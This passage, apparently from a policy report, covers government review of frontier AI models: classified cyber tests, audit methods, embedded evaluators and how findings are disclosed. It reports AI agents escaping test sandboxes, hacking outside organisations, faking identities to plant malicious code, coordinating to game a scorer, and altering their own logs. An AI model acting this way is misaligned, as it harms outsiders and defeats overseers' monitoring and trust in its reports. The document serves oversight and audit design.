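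The benchmark is classified, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed its threshold. The government can then access a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", according to the White House's text of the order. These partners get the model early, so the public release may come later.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that, according to people familiar with the plans who spoke to Politico, it also exempts cheaper models from US developers. Officials can test an open model after its release without asking anyone, but by then the developer can't withdraw it and skilled users can remove its safeguards. Testing before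 release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for one the developer can withdraw.

Five Democratic senators asked in August who would decide which models are a risk and how a developer could appeal. They wanted a public answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed list of cyber tests could help attackers choose or improve a model. But without any published standard, Developer D's customers can't know what the government's testing of its model means.

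*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the thresholds while keeping the test methods secret. US export rules did this for decades, for example by stating which encryption key lengths required a review. A developer might try to keep its model just under a published threshold, but that would be hard without seeing the tests. The proposal would give companies more certainty with little loss of security.

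#### Whether 30 days is enough

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14 days. Whether 30 days is enough depends on the test.

If testers already have a mock network, they can run dozens of copies at once and finish within days. Testers can also find out quickly that a safeguard is weak, as the GAO did. Thirty days is too short to build a new kind of test, run a proper trial with volunteers, or gain much confidence that safeguards will hold. British testers spent about three months on ChatGPT Agent.

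A longer testing window wouldn't solve the problem of late changes. In AISI's tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview did things that the earlier one had not, although both had the same name. If Developer D hands over its model on day 1 and keeps training it until day 80, officials will have tested a different model from the one it releases. It would be better to split the government's access into a long early period and a short one just before release.

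#### What a cyber-only threshold misses

A model that is poor at hacking could stay below the threshold and avoid the review even if it is very good at biology or helps people build bombs (the subject of half of the GAO's tests). Officials could then rely only on CAISI's separate agreements.

A threshold for cyber ability also does not account for safeguards. Two models might score the same on the classified benchmark even though one refuses almost every request to attack a network and the other helps anyone who asks. Officials who knew only the score would treat both alike, although the second poses a much greater risk to the public.

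### When a test reaches real organisations

Evaluations can themselves be dangerous. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at cyber exercises with seven models. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see what the models could do at their best.

AISI reported that an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic counts nine incidents in Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one for every five runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). At that rate, 40 runs of Developer D's model on an open connection would produce about eight incidents.

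In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It created a fake identity to submit the code and another to vouch for it, then sent deceptive emails to the developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It had picked them because names in the exercise happened to match names on the internet. A developer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

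AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, leaves unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real. At one point the model reasoned that the website was probably genuine, yet it seems to have kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. Testers shouldn't rely on a model to work out where the exercise ends.

Testers can't rely on written instructions either. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during cyber evaluations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.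 A second testing body, in addition to AISI, reported that leading models had tried to compromise outsiders' systems during evaluations in July, and sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The models reached the internet in different ways, so no single precaution would have prevented every case.

| Case | How the models got out | Precaution |
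|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, which led to the Hugging Face breach | They exploited an unknown flaw in an isolated environment | Put a second, separate barrier behind the first |
| Anthropic's tests with a partner | Someone had left the connection open by mistake | Try to reach the internet from inside the test before letting the model in |
| AISI's July exercise | AISI allowed internet access on purpose | Allow only a short list of addresses, or build a copy of the websites the model needs |

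#### Isolation and monitoring

For most tests, the safest choice is a network with no physical connection to the outside. If a model needs to look something up, testers can give it a stored copy of the relevant pages. They should also check that the model can solve the exercise by the intended route, because a model that is stuck may look for another way in. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that AISI is adding that check, along with stricter internet controls and live monitoring.

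AISI's security staff discovered the problem on 28 July, when they noticed traffic going through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They contained it within about an hour. But the activity had started on 25 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. During a dangerous test, a person or a separate program should watch the agents' actions as they happen and be able to stop every run at once.

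Testers should also keep full records and review them afterwards. After the July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 saved transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

#### Liability

The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and it doesn't mention testers. A tester whose model escapes by accident is unlikely to face criminal charges, but one who leaves the model running after an alarm would have a much weaker defence.

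Victims who want compensation can sometimes claim against the US government for its employees' negligence, but the law exempts many policy decisions and generally doesn't cover contractors. If a small company's server crashed, the agency, the testing firm and Developer D could all blame one another.

Before the first test, the parties should agree in writing who will pay the victim if a test causes an intrusion. A sensible rule is that whoever controlled the barrier that failed pays, unless another party gave false information about the barrier, in which case that party pays. If Developer D wrongly said that a server had no internet connection, Developer D would pay. Private testers should carry insurance. Every party should have to tell a victim about an intrusion within a day, even if the parties still disagree about who was at fault.

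### A test plan for Developer D

Three groups from the earlier staffing plan will do this work: the cyber capability testers, the biological and chemical capability testers, and the private safeguards testers. Each group should reserve one week to test the final version of the model. Developer D would have to agree to this second period of access, because the June order describes only one period of up to 30 days.

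| Weeks | Work | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials write down the thresholds. The testers check that the test network is isolated. The NSA's testers start on the classified benchmark | Reduced safeguards |
| 2–4 | CAISI's testers run the mock networks. The weapons experts test biological and chemical knowledge with harmless substitute tasks | Reduced safeguards |
| 5–9 | The private firm attacks the safeguards, partly through ordinary accounts that the company's monitoring staff don't know about | The version meant for customers |
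| 10–11 | Developer D fixes the weaknesses and finishes the model by day 77 | – |
| 12 | All three groups repeat their most revealing tests | Final version, with and without safeguards |
| 13 | The testers give their results to the team leader before day 90 | – |

Developer D should calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, in week 12 and again on the day of release. If the two codes differ, the company is about to release an untested version of the model. The safeguards need a separate record of their settings, because the company can change a filter without changing the weights.

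The thresholds below are examples. Each states what would count as a serious finding, and officials would decide later what to do about it.

| Test | Amount of testing | Serious finding |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a mock company network without defenders | 40 runs of up to 100 million tokens | One complete takeover |
| Take over a similar network with active defenders | 40 runs of up to 100 million tokens | One complete takeover |
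| Solve substitute tasks in biology and chemistry | 200 tasks, with specialists doing a sample for comparison | The model does as well as the specialists |
| Get forbidden help from the customer version | Four testers for five weeks | A method that works repeatedly, with a record of how many hours it took to find |

If the model fails all 40 runs on a network, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, by the formula used for failed break-ins. The two sets of runs would use up to 8 billion tokens. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that would cost under $40,000, though Developer D's model may be more expensive. The testers' time is likely to cost far more than the computing, so there is little reason to stop at ten runs.

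Three weeks isn't long enough for a trial with volunteers on biological weapons, so the experts can show whether the model has dangerous knowledge, but not how much it would help a beginner. If they find such knowledge, officials should ask Developer D to keep the strictest safeguards on those subjects until someone has done the trial.

The cyber testers should do one run and read the whole record before they launch the other 39. If the model tries to leave the test network, they should stop, repair the barrier and report the attempt to the team leader the same day. They should also include the attempt in the test results, because a model that looks for a way out of a test may do the same when it works as an agent inside Developer D.

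## Checking internal controls, records and incidents

Developer D could pass the penetration test and the evaluations while breaking its own safety rules. Suppose its policy requires staff to monitor every AI agent that runs on an unreleased model, but one research team switched the monitoring off in October because it slowed their work. The penetration testers would have no reason to look for this, and the model would score the same on the evaluations. Officials would find out only by reading records and talking to staff.

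Tests of networks and models also reveal little about how a company uses unreleased models or whether it reports its failures. Both mattered in the Hugging Face breach. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test and that its monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions.

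Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's governance, lists decisions that staff faced before and after the agents escaped: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when they found models coordinating, and how soon to resume. The group is a critic of the company, but its list is a good starting point for an auditor.

### Auditing one claim at a time

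An auditor will learn more by trying to disprove one of Developer D's written claims than by asking whether it takes safety seriously, which will get a polished presentation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside evaluations this way. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models secretly working against it. One is that the model never attempted this while in use inside the company, and officials could check that claim only from the company's records.

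Here is an invented claim from Developer D's safety policy: "We monitor every AI agent that runs on an unreleased model, and a member of staff reviews each serious alert within 24 hours."

The auditors and Developer D first agree on definitions. A "serious" alert is one in the top two grades of the monitoring system, and a review counts only if a named person opened the agent's record. Without these definitions, Developer D could later say that a missed alert had not been serious. The audit covers 1 September to 30 November.

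The auditors then write down what evidence they expect before they ask for any of it.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer D monitors every agent | A monitoring log for every run in the computing schedule | Runs without a log; requests to switch monitoring off |
| A person reviews each serious alert | A name and notes for each review | Alerts that a program closed; dozens closed in the same minute |
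| Reviews happen within 24 hours | Times recorded automatically | Reviews that someone entered later and backdated |

Next, the auditors compare two complete lists of agent runs kept by different teams. A computer can match the lists in minutes, so they don't need to sample. The program that assigns chips to jobs shows 12,000 runs, but the monitoring system has logs for only 11,940. All 60 missing runs belong to one research team.

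Checking the alerts takes human judgement, so the auditors themselves pick a random sample of 59 from the 900 serious alerts. By the formula used for failed break-ins, if staff had failed to review 5% of the alerts, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unreviewed alert. The auditors find two that a program closed without anyone opening the record. That suggests a failure rate of about 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 12%, or roughly 4 to 105 of the 900 alerts.

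Random samples often miss rare failures. If staff had mishandled only five of the 900 alerts, a sample of 59 would miss all five about 71% of the time. The auditors should also read every alert about an agent that tried to leave its test network, since even one failure there could be serious.

The auditors then interview people separately and on the same day, so that nobody can compare answers. They ask what happened the last time an alert came in, because people asked about the policy would only recite it. The research team's manager says that the head of safety allowed the team to switch monitoring off, but the head of safety says that nobody asked him. In a chat from October, the manager asks him and he replies, "Fine for now."

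He may have forgotten, so the auditors should show him the message before drawing a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. If he can't explain the message, it may matter more than the missing logs, because officials are relying on his word for other claims too.

If each claim takes two auditors a week, the six auditors in Developer D's review could check at most 24 claims in eight weeks. They also have to trace the weights, so they should pick about ten claims that would do the most harm if false. At AAL-2, the assurance level planned for this audit, they still couldn't rule out that the company had falsified both lists.

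### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators found when OpenAI let them look into how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

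| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits | A continuing presence |
| Agents' records | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | Exact times for most actions, and small parts of most transcripts |
| Agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board the agents used | Messages sent by other routes |
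| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved | The model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Company | Conversations with nine researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's data; they had to ask for each dataset |

The investigators established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators also found that agents had faked small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts.

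To check whether the data was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is the same kind of cross-check as comparing Developer D's two lists, and it makes the main findings much more credible.

The investigators were due to spend only two days on site. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Until then, they had mistaken one agent's name for a phase of a project. If they had stopped after two days, their report would have been less complete and partly wrong.

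Even six days was too short for three people to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The report's overall findings are therefore more reliable than its accounts of individual agents.

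The agreed scope left out much of what an official would want to know. METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company investigated itself, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigation also excluded similar behaviour during training, which went back to May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but validation by a company's own contractor is weaker evidence.

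METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about this.

According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. OpenAI provided most of the transcripts and some interviews. It also locked its model away, which was sensible for security but made some questions impossible to answer. If agents at Developer D caused a similar incident, officials should ask the company to keep the model in an isolated environment where investigators can question it.

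### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer and has continuing access to its systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has gone further so far. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the highest. OpenAI admitted four organisations in November, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for any of them.

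| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company computers, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of one risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve it |
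| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay secret |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is also not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models. This is a serious limit, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal-only, and a public report under the same terms could not have included any results on it.

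Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI's programme more broadly in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes, fairly on the published terms, that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

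#### What continuing access adds

An inspection just before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites this to argue for continuing access. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it hopes to do the work, but the dates support it, as agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

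Evaluators who stay can also follow up a strange result the next morning and learn which employees know what. At Developer D, an evaluator with access to the internal chat in October might have seen the request to switch off monitoring, which the auditors who arrived in December had to reconstruct.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month pilot review of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A shorter review like this is useful for comparing several companies over the same period, but a company that knows the dates can tidy up beforehand.

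#### How independence may erode

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

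Evaluators have already accepted tight conditions to get access. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as recently as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced the more generous terms for METR, so outside pressure may have helped.

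Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

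Developer D's embedded evaluators should follow that rule, and officials should replace about half of them each year. New evaluators will take weeks to learn the company's systems, but they will question habits the others no longer notice.

### The developer's own auditors

Many large organisations also have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how internal auditors could review an AI developer's models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and the way managers make decisions. Reviews of management stay valid longest, and tests of models go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways round safeguards.

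Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders, can work all year, and pose less risk of leaks because fewer secrets leave the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an in-house chief auditor with outside specialists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects each signatory to make its board, or a similar body, responsible for checking how well the company manages systemic risk.

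However, a government shouldn't rely on internal auditors alone. The company pays them, and its board decides what they examine. They may be reluctant to criticise a founder who dominates the board, and they may have no duty to tell officials what they find. The paper also offers little evidence of how well internal audit works at AI developers, because it is an analysis of options.

Officials should ask Developer D for every internal audit report from the past two years, repeat some of the checks, and see what managers did about the findings. If the internal auditors had reported the missing monitoring in October and nobody had acted, the company could no longer claim it was an oversight.

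### What should trigger an unscheduled audit

A yearly audit is too slow when something has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend additional reviews after major changes such as serious incidents. But officials first have to hear about the incident, which may take months. Gioino reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach later turned out to have breached a second company. A wave of admissions of similar incidents followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

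California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has yet to test that allegation. If each incident needed only two person-weeks of auditing, 80 would take 160 person-weeks, or more than three auditors working full time for a year. Officials therefore need to decide in advance which events justify an audit. These are examples for Developer D:

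| Event | What the auditors check first |
|---|---|
| An AI agent acts on an outsider's system without permission | Whether the agent reached other systems, and who knew |
| Someone copies or tries to copy the weights | Access logs for every copy |
| A victim or journalist reveals an incident that the company didn't report | Whether staff missed it or managers held it back |
| An employee provides evidence that a safety claim is false | The records behind that claim |

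The visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department would meet the first test. Officials told the company to correct the problem, but an audit could also have checked how the agents reached a live government service, whether they had used other such services, and how long the company took to notice.

Auditors should begin any unscheduled audit by asking the developer to preserve its records. Some evidence in the Hugging Face case was missing because the agents' computing environments had reset, and some agents had tried to alter their own logs. Developer D should copy the relevant logs within hours to storage that its agents can't reach.

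#### Protecting employees who report problems

Employees may know about an incident long before officials do, but they may not feel safe talking about it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. That fear could damage an audit, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

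Before the review starts, Developer D should therefore promise in writing that staff can speak privately to the auditors, and that doing so will not count as a breach of confidentiality. The promise should name the officials who may receive documents, because a company has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from sending its secrets to just anyone. A contract gives weaker protection than a law, but it would at least make the rules clear to both sides.

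If an engineer reports that a team has switched off its monitoring, auditors should treat this as a lead and check it against the computing schedule. They should request records from several teams so that managers can't easily work out who made the report.

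## Reporting findings and deciding who sees them

A finding is a weakness or a breach of a standard, recorded with its evidence and severity. "Monitoring is poor" is a bad finding because Developer D wouldn't know what to fix. "From September to November, 60 of 12,000 agent runs had no monitoring log, and all 60 belonged to one research team" is much better, because the company would know where to look and the auditors could repeat the count later.

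### Grades and deadlines

Officials can use an existing grading scheme from FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, which has new rules on how suppliers must handle weaknesses. The rules are compulsory from 7 December 2026, a date FedRAMP brought forward to match a directive that CISA issued to civilian agencies in June (FedRAMP, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that the directive gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

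FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) grades each weakness from N1 to N5 by the harm it could do to the agencies that use the service. An N1 weakness would barely affect them, while an N5 could cripple more than one agency. These definitions don't cover stolen weights or dangerous models, so the meanings below are invented for Developer D. The deadlines come from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) and apply to Class D, the strictest class. Class D was called "High" until this year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

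| Grade | Meaning for Developer D | Exploitable and reachable from the internet | Exploitable but not reachable from the internet | Unlikely to be exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Nothing else stands between an attacker and the weights, or between the model and serious harm to outsiders | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | One more barrier would have to fail | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
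| N3 | Several more barriers would have to fail | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | Limited harm, such as a leak of ordinary business data | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |
| N1 | Almost no harm | Routine maintenance | Routine maintenance | Routine maintenance |

The time limit runs from when the company has evaluated the weakness, and that evaluation should take a Class D supplier no more than two days. By the deadline, the company must have lowered the weakness's grade, though it needn't have finished the repair. FedRAMP calls lowering the grade mitigation and removing the weakness completely remediation. For example, Developer D might disconnect a faulty server within 12 hours, then take several weeks to rewrite the software.

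Flaws need quick mitigation because attackers can move quickly. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes Google research on a flaw that an AI agent discovered in remote-access software. One group of attackers used it within four days of its publication, and five more within a week. FedRAMP's two least strict classes, A and B, allow four days to mitigate the worst flaws, which could be too long for a company facing Developer D's enemies. Repairs are harder to speed up than mitigation. Aspen Digital argues that finding flaws no longer slows defenders down, and that confirming and patching them now takes most of the time.

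Under FedRAMP, suppliers "should" meet these deadlines, so officials would have to make them binding in Developer D's agreement. FedRAMP also lets suppliers grade their own weaknesses, but at Developer D the specialist who made the finding should grade it, with any objection from the company on record. The FedRAMP record includes a finding's source, its past and present grades and the next target date, but not who is responsible for fixing it. For each finding, Developer D's record should also list one manager with the authority and budget to fix it.

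### Three findings from Developer D

| | Supplier weakness | Unsafe model capability | Broken internal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | In week 9, testers took over a supplier's helpdesk program from the internet and found a server password in staff messages. A second approval still protected the weights | In week 4, the model took over a defended mock network in 2 of 40 runs with its safeguards reduced | In week 5, auditors found 60 agent runs without monitoring logs |
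| Owner | Head of IT | Head of safeguards | Chief operating officer |
| Grade and first deadline | N4, 2 days | N5, 1 day | N3, 16 days |
| Mitigation | Change the password and limit the program to one message channel, which lowers the grade to N2 | Restrict that version to a few named staff on isolated computers, which lowers the grade to N3 | Restore the team's monitoring |
| Repair | The supplier patches the program within 24 days of the evaluation | None without retraining the model | Block any agent run that starts without a log |
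| Retest | Testers repeat the attack in week 12 | Testers attack the final safeguards in week 12 | Auditors compare the two lists of runs again after two weeks |

The supplier has to write the patch for its program, but Developer D's head of IT should be responsible for the finding, because she can cut the program's permissions without waiting for anyone. If the evaluation ends on day 58, the patch is due by day 82, which leaves two days of week 12 for the retest.

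The scheme fits the model's hacking ability less well. Only Developer D's staff and internal agents can use the model before its release on day 90, when it opens to all customers. If the safeguards don't hold then, the finding returns to N5, so the release is the deadline that matters. Even if the safeguards pass the retest, the model still has the ability, and someone who stole the model could use it. FedRAMP also has a label for this. A supplier that won't fully mitigate or repair a weakness within 192 days must list it as "accepted" and explain why.

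The broken rule fits well because FedRAMP treats an out-of-date description of a security control as a weakness. Developer D could make its policy accurate again by changing "every AI agent" to "most AI agents", but some agents would still be running unmonitored, so officials should refuse to close the finding because of that edit alone. The head of safety shouldn't be responsible for the finding, because he wrote "Fine for now" when the team asked to switch monitoring off.

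In any retest, testers should repeat the original attack and then try variations, because a filter that blocks the exact prompt in the report may let through the same request in French.

### Who needs to read what

FedRAMP's disclosure rule is a good guide. It requires suppliers to give all relevant parties enough information to judge the risk, but forbids them from carelessly revealing details that would probably help an attacker.

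| Reader | What it has to decide | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer D | How to fix each finding | Everything except classified thresholds and the names of staff who spoke in confidence |
| A supplier with a flaw | How to patch its product | Full details of that flaw and nothing about Developer D's other defences |
| CAISI, as lead agency | Whether a finding is closed | Every finding, with its evidence |
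| Other agencies | Whether their own systems or duties are affected | Findings in their subject, and flaws in products they use |
| Allied governments | Whether to use the model, and how to protect their networks | The model's dangerous abilities and how the team tested them |
| Congress | Whether the law and the budget are adequate | Numbers of findings by grade, overdue fixes, and a classified briefing on the worst |
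| The public | Whether to trust the company and its auditors | What the team tested and left out, the main results and any disagreements |

Allies may now depend more on US reports. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British testing institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review future frontier models.

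### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is clearest when a flaw has not been fixed, although some flaws are much more dangerous than others. In Google's data, attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Developer D's flaws are more likely than average to be exploited because spies have an unusually strong reason to use them. Trade secrets can justify withholding details for as long as the secrets are valuable, but secrecy about a flaw should usually end soon after it is fixed.

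One argument for publication is that people knew about this summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, as Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield wrote in August. A victim can also disclose an attack, but it may not know who attacked it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) fear that the law might not have required the companies to disclose, and Goyal and colleagues confirm that it didn't for the Hugging Face breach. California requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and the breach didn't meet the state's narrow definition.

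Publication also lets outsiders check the auditor. If Developer D's audit report says that testers made 20 attempts to steal the weights, a reader can ask whether they were 20 different attacks or one attack repeated. If the report is secret, outsiders can't ask such questions, and a careless auditor might never be found out.

### The dispute over independent reviews

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported that in private talks both companies sought strict control over publication because they worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

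Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

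The companies' fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who learns a valuable training technique will still know it when working with the next lab. But a trade secret may also explain a risk. Suppose Developer D's agents hide their mistakes because a secret training method rewards them for looking successful. If the public report left out the method, readers would learn only that the agents hide mistakes, and other labs using the same method wouldn't know to check their own agents.

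Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Evaluators who want to be invited back may soften a report even if the company doesn't edit it. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The September accord with the White House doesn't specify how to conduct independent reviews.

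An opinion column, Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, suggests a sensible compromise in which the evaluator controls the conclusions, the company can correct errors and point out dangerous details, and an independent security expert decides what to withhold. The published version includes the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. For Developer D, the expert could be a CAISI official from outside the review team. The official would have ten working days to decide, so that the company can't delay a report by arguing. The expert would need advice on trade secrets, which a security specialist may not be able to judge.

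The company could still limit the report by limiting what the evaluators see. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research allows OpenAI to withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The report should therefore also list every request the company refused.

### Criticism of the classified US tests

The government has been more secretive about its own reviews than the threat from hackers requires. It has classified the tests, and in August it told a few companies that it wouldn't publish the framework that governs the tests. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports an industry worry that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing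 regime". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the same complaint from smaller developers.

Organisations on both the left and the right have asked the White House to release the framework. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft and sent joint comments. If three large companies could see the rules without endangering national security, a smaller rival that wants to follow them probably could too.

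The public has also lost a source of results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, says administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while the government put the executive order into effect. CAISI could resume the reports without revealing any classified test if it left out the prompts and attack methods.

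### When the reader is also a spy agency

The NSA protects sensitive US systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it learns of a flaw in a common program that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, which protects the program's users, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) describes how the government decides whether to disclose a security flaw. An agency reports the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, then makes the decision. The policy favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using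 the flaw. The individual decisions are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the board applies that exception.

The process covers only new flaws that aren't publicly known, and the charter counts a flaw as known once its maker is aware of it. It also leaves out systems that someone has merely set up badly. Nobody has published a decision about an AI developer, so these are readings of the charter:

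| Discovery | Does the VEP apply? |
|---|---|
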